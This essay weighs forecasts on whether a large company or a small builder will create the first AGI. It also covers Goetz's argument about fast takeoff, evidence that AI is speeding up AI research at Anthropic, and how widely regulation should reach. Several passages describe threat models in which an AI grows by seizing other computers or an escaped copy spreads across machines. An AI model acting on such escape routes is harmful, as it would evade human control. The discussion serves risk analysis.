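Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks in *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) whether that group will belong to a for-profit corporation. Its forecasters put the chance at 89 percent in October 2025 and 87 percent in late October 2026. On a separate question, they put the chance of a government project at 11 percent in late October 2026. On a companion question by the user MaxR, they put the chance of a university group at 4 percent in about October 2024.

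In July 2025, Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) gave for-profit groups a 76 percent chance, governments 15 percent, the open-source community 5 percent and universities 4 percent. Goetz's hackers fit best in the open-source category. "Transformative" usually means that AI changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is a higher standard than Goetz's.

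Forecasters on Metaculus favour Google's parent, Alphabet, the company Goetz chose. In November 2025, forecasters on *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave Alphabet a 34.6 percent chance, OpenAI 21.2 and Anthropic 18.2. By June 2026, Alphabet was at 33.1 percent, and Anthropic had risen to 26.4, passing OpenAI at 21.6. Only 78 people had contributed to these figures.

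Small builders do worst on Manifold, where people bet play money. In November 2025, its market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave 0.7 percent to universities, independent researchers and non-profits combined. OpenAI and Microsoft together had 29 percent, Google 24 percent and governments 9 percent. But if nobody has revealed such a system by 2030, the market pays out on whoever has made the most progress. This favours companies whose progress is already visible and gives almost no weight to a sudden insight after 2029.

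Another market, on Manifold, gave a 67 percent chance in April 2026 that AGI will come from a company whose primary product involves selling access to a model. It defines AGI as a single model that can solve any "human-complete" task, but "human-complete" has no settled meaning.

In the worked example, a 0.7 percent chance for everyone else would imply about 99 percent confidence in a minimum cost, and the 9 percent that Metaculus gave to universities and open-source developers would imply about 89 percent. Both comparisons are rough because even a three-person start-up is a for-profit company. The forecasts indicate that a company will probably be first, but they are weaker evidence of how much that company will have spent.

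The government figure is also hard to interpret. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI to launch in February 2028, more than two years before their median date for AGI. Yet they gave only an 11 percent chance that a government project would be first. Perhaps they expect such a project to start too late, or to pay companies to build AGI.

### Why Goetz cared about the builder's size

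Goetz wanted to know who would build the first advanced AI because he thought the builder affected how quickly it could become far more capable. In *I know when the Singularity will occur*, he assumed that this AI would be about as intelligent on a desktop as in Google's data centres.

The desktop AI could grow easily by taking over other computers. A million times the processing power would make it smarter, and it could then redesign itself. Goetz thought an AI that already needed Google's servers couldn't grow this way, because all the computers on Earth had only ten to a hundred times the processing power of those servers. To grow further, it would have to improve its own design. He thought this required it to be smarter than the best human AI researchers, while the first AI would be no smarter than an average person.

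Today's distribution of compute fits his picture fairly well. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so an AI that needed all of OpenAI's processors could increase its compute by at most a factor of seven to ten. An AI that ran on a single H100 could in principle increase its compute by a factor of more than ten million.

To continue the example, suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 0.6 after a small first builder and 0.1 after a large one. The total is

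0.16 × 0.6 + 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.18.

A forecaster who thought small and large builders equally likely would have put the chance of a fast takeoff at 0.35, so the reweighting roughly halves it, to 0.18. Slightly more than half of that 0.18 still comes from the small-builder scenario.

### Replies to the takeoff argument

The commenter who wrote software at Google thought Goetz had it backwards. If a small AI becomes dangerous by acquiring a large part of the world's computers, an AI that starts with them should be more dangerous. It would also have Google's researchers to help it, and together they would probably find the small, efficient design sooner than an independent human team.

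Goetz answered that this gave the large AI too much credit, since it would be no smarter than the small one. The programmer objected that acquiring servers and spreading a program across them are difficult too, so cutting a program's requirements wasn't obviously much harder. Goetz replied that websites add servers routinely, while algorithms improve fundamentally perhaps once a decade. A large AI would have to shrink its own requirements enormously before it could grow as the small one does.

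The programmer conceded that a large AI might take off more slowly, but argued that Google's resources would make a takeoff happen sooner and might make it more likely overall. Goetz agreed that it would come earlier, but "with more advance warning, at least to someone".

Another commenter, who thought the algorithm was the hard part, expected Google's computers to shorten a takeoff from a month to a day. Like the programmer's objection, this view would reverse the two probabilities in the example. If a fast takeoff is more likely when the first builder is large, giving large builders more weight raises the estimated probability of a fast takeoff.

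### What AI-assisted research adds

Evidence from 2026 undermines Goetz's premise that an AI must be smarter than its designers before it can speed up the design of its successors. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

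The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's internal index of capability (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

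Yet these systems still need people. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An AI weaker than its designers can therefore help them find better designs, much as the Google programmer expected.

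The same evidence also shows what slows the process down. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates in three steps how much extra research labour it takes to double the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. (This corresponds to compute having supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth.) Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
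2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Researchers must then work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure for the total is 10 times.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. They were judging their own work in informal polls, so the agreement is only weak support. But if Cotra's estimate is about right, a tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress, far less than an overnight takeoff would require. With experimental compute fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour would make methods improve only ten times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

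OpenAI's own measurements also show uneven progress. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A hobbyist with $10,000 could afford the median researcher's usage for about four days.

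Goetz also pictured a single mind that needed a whole data centre to run. Developers now use data centres to train a model, then run many copies of it, each on a small part of the hardware. A stolen or escaped copy could run elsewhere and use additional machines to run more copies. More copies don't necessarily make a smarter system. Still, if a large organization builds the first advanced AI, that offers less protection than Goetz supposed against the AI growing by seizing computers.

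All this is a reason to raise the example's 0.1 chance of a fast takeoff after a large first builder. If that chance is 0.4, the total becomes 0.43, compared with 0.50 at even odds. Reweighting then lowers the forecast by 7 percentage points instead of 17. If the chance is 0.6, the size of the first builder doesn't affect the forecast.

METR's evidence can't settle what the number should be. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Rodriguez reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

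The programmer's point about timing has also held up well. In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was that superintelligence would arrive 28 months after a weak form of AGI. If a large builder created its AI eight years before a hobbyist could, and that AI took 28 months to become superintelligent, the large builder would still reach superintelligence more than five years before the hobbyist, even if the hobbyist's AI needed only one night. The slower takeoff gives people more time to react after the first AI exists but less time to prepare beforehand.

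How useful the warning is depends on who receives it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models, including three that the company finished training between July and October. The "someone" Goetz refers to was at first Anthropic itself. The public learned about the acceleration because Anthropic invited METR in.

### Forecasting the date from the largest budget

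Some forecasts of when AI will arrive give the largest spenders nearly all the weight. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model uses quantities such as the computing power of the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. That date depends on the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms and spending on the most expensive training run, as Hadshar explains in a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, but not on the number of hackers.

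Cotra's best-guess model gave about a 46 percent chance that the compute would be attainable by 2050, and she gave 2050 as her own median date. Two years later she moved it to 2040. The institute also ran her model with forecasts of hardware, spending and efficiency made in 2022 by superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting. With those inputs, the chance was 35 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. Forecasts of what the largest spenders can afford can therefore move the date by decades.

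Growth in the largest budget matters even over a few years. If a system costs 100 times what the leader can spend today, its cost falls 4.2-fold a year, and the leader's budget grows 2.4-fold a year, the leader can afford it in two years. If the budget stops growing, it takes 3.2 years. But if the first AI depends on an insight that any researcher might have, a freeze in the largest budgets has much less effect. A forecaster with 80 percent credence that the first AI has a minimum cost should therefore respond strongly, though not fully, to news about investment.

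When the first advanced AI arrives is also evidence about who built it, because the longer the largest spenders go without succeeding, the more likely it is that they lack a necessary insight. Suppose the chance that it arrives by 2030 is 60 percent if it has a minimum cost and 20 percent if it needs an insight. With the example's credences, builders other than the largest spenders then have a 6 percent chance of being first if it arrives by 2030 and a 27 percent chance if it arrives later.

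In 2026, however, forecast dates moved earlier. Metaculus's median date for the first general AI went from December 2032 in June to November 2030 by late October. This question sets a higher standard than Goetz's because it also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. After METR's report, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. If these short timelines are right, small builders have even less time to find a different method.

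### Which developers the rules should cover

A legislator who expects a large corporation to be first can write a narrow law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. At $3 an hour for an H100, training on that scale costs roughly $200 million. The law leaves hobbyists and university groups alone, and officials have only a few companies to supervise.

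Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a far lower limit in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would make it illegal to keep more than about eight of the most advanced processors of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H100s would need about a thousand years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so this limit makes sense only if somebody might find a method that needs far less computation.

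If Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, even a limit of eight processors may be too high. In about ten weeks, eight H100s could finish the training run he considers sufficient, and he guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough. A government that took this seriously would have to control ordinary gaming computers or the spread of research, which would place a much greater burden on people who have nothing to do with advanced AI.

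In the example, a law regulating only the largest spenders covers 84 percent of the chance of being first. With Goetz's kind of takeoff, where the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.6 if a smaller spender is first and 0.1 if one of the largest is, the law covers only 47 percent of the chance of a fast takeoff. If the 0.1 rises to 0.4, it covers 78 percent. Evidence that large companies' AI can speed up its own development therefore strengthens the case for focusing regulation on them.

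### When an unlikely scenario deserves effort

A small first builder could deserve a good deal of attention even if it is unlikely, because it might do more harm. It would probably have no security staff or outside auditors, and officials might not know it existed. In the example, the chance that the first builder is small is only 16 percent. If the harm from a small builder would be three times as great on average as from a larger one, small builders would account for 36 percent of the expected harm. If it would be a little over five times as great, they would account for half.

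Effort should also depend on how much good it can do. If an AI from a small builder would do three times as much harm as one from a large builder, a programme aimed at small builders has to prevent 1.75 percent of their expected harm to match one that prevents 1 percent of the expected harm from large builders. This may be easy if nobody has worked on the problem, since the first measures are often the most useful. It may be impossible if the builder is one of millions of people with a suitable computer. If small builders are too hard to watch, it makes more sense to look for other safeguards than to spend money on surveillance that won't find them.

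Withholding methods is one such safeguard, and it takes little effort. McCandlish said Anthropic redacted METR's report partly for commercial reasons and partly to avoid showing others how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Secrecy that slows small builders therefore also hides information about the large company, which is more likely to be first under this forecast.
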